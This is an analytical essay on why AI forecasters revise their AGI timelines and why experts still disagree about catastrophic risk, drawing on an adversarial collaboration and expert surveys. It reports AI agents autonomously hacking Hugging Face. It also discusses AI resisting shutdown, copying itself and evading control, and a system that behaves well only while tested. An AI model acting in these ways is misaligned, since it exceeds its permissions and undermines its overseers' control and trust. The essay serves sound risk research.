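Greenblatt reasoned this way in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations. He did not think this alone justified much of a change to his forecast, because some models are bound to improve on their predecessors more than others. But the next models also exceeded the expectations he had formed after seeing those two, so he moved his dates earlier.

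If forecasters overreact, they will tend to undo their revisions later. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had each reversed about half of their 2025 revisions, which is consistent with overreaction but also with responding properly to bad news followed by good news. They work together and saw the same models, so their reversals are closer to one piece of evidence than two, and a single reversal can't show a habit of overreacting. LEAP's panelists are less likely to be overreacting, since most of them hardly changed their forecasts.

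### Do they copy one another?

Forecasters acknowledge that other people's opinions influence them. Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because of "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Kokotajlo credited his move to 2028 mainly to an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed. In August 2026 he estimated from the data that uplift was doubling about every 3.6 months, but he used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. With his own figure, the simple calculation above would have given a date about six months earlier. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster first described his views as between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but decided that this wasn't very accurate after examining his own numbers more closely.

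In 2022, Cotra described feeling pressure to move her dates earlier. Most of her friends and colleagues expected AGI soon, and she constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although most of the world would have called them too early. She also felt pressure not to move them too far, because a large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable. She did not know how to correct for either pressure.

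A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's original date in advance. The reader argued that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else to keep the answer respectable. Alexander replied that she could have adjusted little, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. The reader answered that she could have adjusted other things, since several other changes in her 2022 revision brought the date forward. Neither of them can prove their case, but the reader conceded that Cotra moved her date before ChatGPT came out and changed the public mood.

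Forecasters are often right to learn from one another, especially from someone who has seen something they haven't, but they can end up counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose Ann tests a new model and moves her date two years earlier. Ben trusts Ann and moves his earlier too. Carol sees both changes and moves hers further than she would have for Ann's alone, although only Ann has tested the model. The forecasters in FutureSearch's comparison know one another's work and mostly follow the same few measurements, so their agreement in early 2026 is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

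## Why do experts who have seen the same progress still disagree?

People who start far apart on AI risk seldom persuade each other, though forecasters who trust one another often revise their forecasts together. For example, Karger and colleagues found that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament materially changed the other side's views. Some readers of the results suspected the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk. Others thought the specialists had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them.

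### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested these suspicions in April and May 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes its 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved the subject experts among them.

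The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

All the participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this more narrowly than Bostrom had, counting only extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived permanently under AI rule would not count.

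Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. But the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already heard the case for AI risk in the tournament and not accepted it. People hearing the arguments for the first time might change their minds more.

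Experts can see the same progress and still disagree because they start from different probabilities. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, Robert Aumann proved that rational people must agree if they start from the same probabilities and know each other's current estimates and rationality. When people start from different probabilities, new evidence can push their estimates further apart. Suppose an event is four times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. After seeing it, someone who started at 0.1% should move to 0.4%, and someone who started at 25% should move to 57%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 57, even though both responded correctly to the same evidence.

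### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", events that people could check by 2030 and that might change somebody's estimate of the risk. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if it happened. These are some of the medians:

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens, sceptics | Chance it happens, concerned | Risk of catastrophe if it happens, sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it happens, concerned |
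|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
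| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |

The METR question was the best at bringing the two sides together, but it would not bring them far. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, the gap would widen to about 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly would. If METR didn't, the gap would shrink to 19.2. The two participants' forecasts combine to a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, so the expected gap is:

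0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

The best question in the study would therefore narrow the gap by about one point, and only because the concerned participant would become less worried if nothing happened.

The mathematics question helps explain why the progress of 2026 has not settled the argument. With the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, AI has presumably met the condition in that question. The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group had, and neither group had expected it to make them much more worried.

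The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 bears more directly on risk. The study's definition of seeking power included autonomous hacking by an AI system, which seems to fit what OpenAI's agents did. Yet even if OpenAI had disabled the system in response, the median sceptic's estimate in 2023 would have risen only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The attack alone doesn't meet the METR condition, which also requires AI to be able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

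Both groups placed most weight on the views of people like themselves. The concerned group would have become far less worried if alignment researchers had, while the median sceptic would not have changed their view at all. There is little sign that alignment researchers have become less worried, since two of the five named researchers, Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, publicly warned of catastrophe in September 2026.

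Participants' predictions about their own future opinions were unstable. They were asked what risk of existential catastrophe they would see if two AI disasters happened by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. The median answer among concerned participants was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides disagreed much less when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

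| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

Many of the sceptics therefore expected serious trouble from AI eventually, but later than the concerned group did. Both groups also thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

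The agreement over a thousand years comes partly from combining very different harms. On the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, the two groups' median estimates were 12% and 0.02%. People who disagree about probabilities can still agree that governments should act. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

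### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

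The experts' opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

Those who saw AI as a tool also tended to know less about AI safety. One term Field asked about was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. According to Field's abstract, 21% of experts had heard of it, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had at most heard of it.

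*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because they differ in their exposure to the main safety arguments. That may be true, but the survey can't establish it, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

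Specialists are certainly self-selected to some extent. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which Field also attended, and people who apply to such a fellowship usually think the danger is real. The safety researchers strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks were overstated, while academics and industry staff leaned slightly towards agreeing.

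Field also tried to change people's minds by having respondents read a short passage. Some read Stuart Russell's argument about badly specified objectives, and others read a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of the passages had a clear effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views either. Unfamiliarity may explain why many ordinary researchers are unconcerned, but it doesn't explain why people who have studied the arguments remain sceptical.

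In Field's detailed results, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract rounds this to 78%). But 42% also agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both, so some of them were probably thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI.

### How fast will AI advance?

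In March 2025, an AAAI panel on the future of AI research, led by Francesca Rossi of IBM, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Similarly, Field found that only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce it. Safety researchers were much more likely to agree than academics or industry staff.

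Part of this disagreement is about words. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI, separates definitional disputes from factual, causal and moral ones. The term "current approaches" needs defining because it could mean only larger models trained on more text, or it could also include models that practise on problems with checkable answers, use other software and work in large teams. A respondent who had the first meaning in mind could be right even if AGI arrives soon. The mathematical results of 2026 make the broader version of the claim harder to defend, but they don't refute it, since proving theorems is only one part of general intelligence.

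Yann LeCun has made the most detailed technical case against language models. He argues that they lack a working model of the physical world, lasting memory and a real ability to plan, and that AI will need to learn much of this from video and other sensory data. He thinks human-level AI is possible but requires a different design, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company to develop one.

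LeCun argues that a language model's errors build up because it produces its answer piece by piece. If each piece has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 100 pieces has only a 37% chance of being right, and a much longer one has almost none. This assumes that mistakes are never corrected. The AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, and if each had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the proof would almost certainly have failed its checks. It passed, so AI can evidently produce very long pieces of correct work when something catches its mistakes. LeCun's argument is stronger for the many practical jobs that have no such checker.

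Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accept that AI's abilities may improve quickly but doubt that the world will change as fast. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Electricity was a normal technology in this sense, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

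By October 2026, AI had not had large effects on growth or employment, roughly as they expected. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction is now less secure, though not refuted, because by July 2026 AI had probably matched superforecasters on one test.

People worried about catastrophe can reply that slow adoption protects the world only from harms that depend on adoption. AI companies can use a new model in their own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to buy it. The attack on Hugging Face started in a test environment and did not depend on customers adopting anything.

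Faster economic growth would not settle the disagreement about how dangerous AI is either. In the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some of the eight argued that AI this useful would have to be under reasonably good control.

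### Can people control it?

LeCun's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0% in *The Economics of p(doom)* and below 1% in a 2023 post that Field cites. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the wish to dominate others comes from evolution and doesn't follow from intelligence. He thinks engineers will choose what AI systems want and build in safeguards, as they do with jet engines.

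Russell repeated his argument that a machine may resist being switched off simply because it couldn't finish its task if it were off. His example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. LeCun replied that nobody competent would build such a robot without safeguards. The attack by OpenAI's agents, which nobody had wanted, suggests that competent developers can make this kind of mistake. The attack is evidence for Russell's mechanism, but much weaker evidence that people couldn't stop such a system.

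One sceptic in the collaboration argued that deception uses up resources, so a deceptive system would perform worse than an honest one and people would notice. A concerned participant replied that an AI trained on human behaviour might imitate that behaviour without sharing the motives behind it, and then act very differently in a situation unlike its training.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the way organisations introduce technology provides protection. A system has to prove itself on smaller decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and one that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early. This is a good answer to stories about machines that misunderstand simple requests, but it is less reassuring about a system that understands what people want and behaves well only while they are testing it.

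### How will society respond?

Many sceptics expected people to notice the danger and act in time. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, because of cost, a coordinated decision or some other reason, while the median concerned participant gave 4%. The concerned participants argued that companies and countries gain too much from moving first, and that AI labs were already skipping straightforward precautions.

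Both sides can find support in events since then. The 2023 call for a pause failed, but by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slowdown, which few people would have predicted three years earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, for example through better computer security, and they worry that restricting who may build AI would concentrate power in a few hands. Resilience is sensible against harms that people can recover and learn from, but it offers less protection if the first disaster kills everyone. Its value therefore depends partly on whether smaller disasters will come first.

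### What counts as evidence?

The most basic disagreement in the collaboration was about how to reason without precedents. Sceptics saw extinction as the end of a long chain of unlikely events. If extinction requires five steps, and each has a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 0.1%. Concerned participants saw survival as requiring everything to go well. If survival requires three things and each has a 90% chance, survival has a 73% chance and catastrophe 27%. Both calculations are correct, and the results are close to the two groups' starting medians. Much of the difference comes from which outcome each group breaks into steps.

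Experts also looked to different precedents. Sceptics thought of earlier technologies, which mostly changed the world slowly, and of false alarms such as the millennium bug. Concerned experts thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relies on long theoretical arguments because it has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while sceptics can simply point to the past. Another reader accepted this but thought it no excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader saw the group's failure to persuade forecasters with good records as a strong sign that its argument was inadequate. That view was reasonable when the study came out, but it has since weakened, because superforecasters have underestimated AI progress by more than the experts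 they disagreed with did.

Some critics reject the subject as speculation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "purely hypothetical". A hypothetical risk can still be large, but critics are right that a percentage doesn't show what evidence is behind it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a risk. If the evidence gave 5% support to a catastrophe and 35% support to there being none, a single estimate of 5% would hide the 60% that the evidence left open.

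Sceptics mostly wanted to see dangerous behaviour before they would worry much more. The concerned group feared that by the time the behaviour was obvious it might be too late, especially if an AI system hid its intentions. Most of them did not go so far as to treat good behaviour as a sign of hidden danger, which would have made their position impossible to test. If METR found none of the three dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant expected to lower their estimate, though only from 25% to about 23%.
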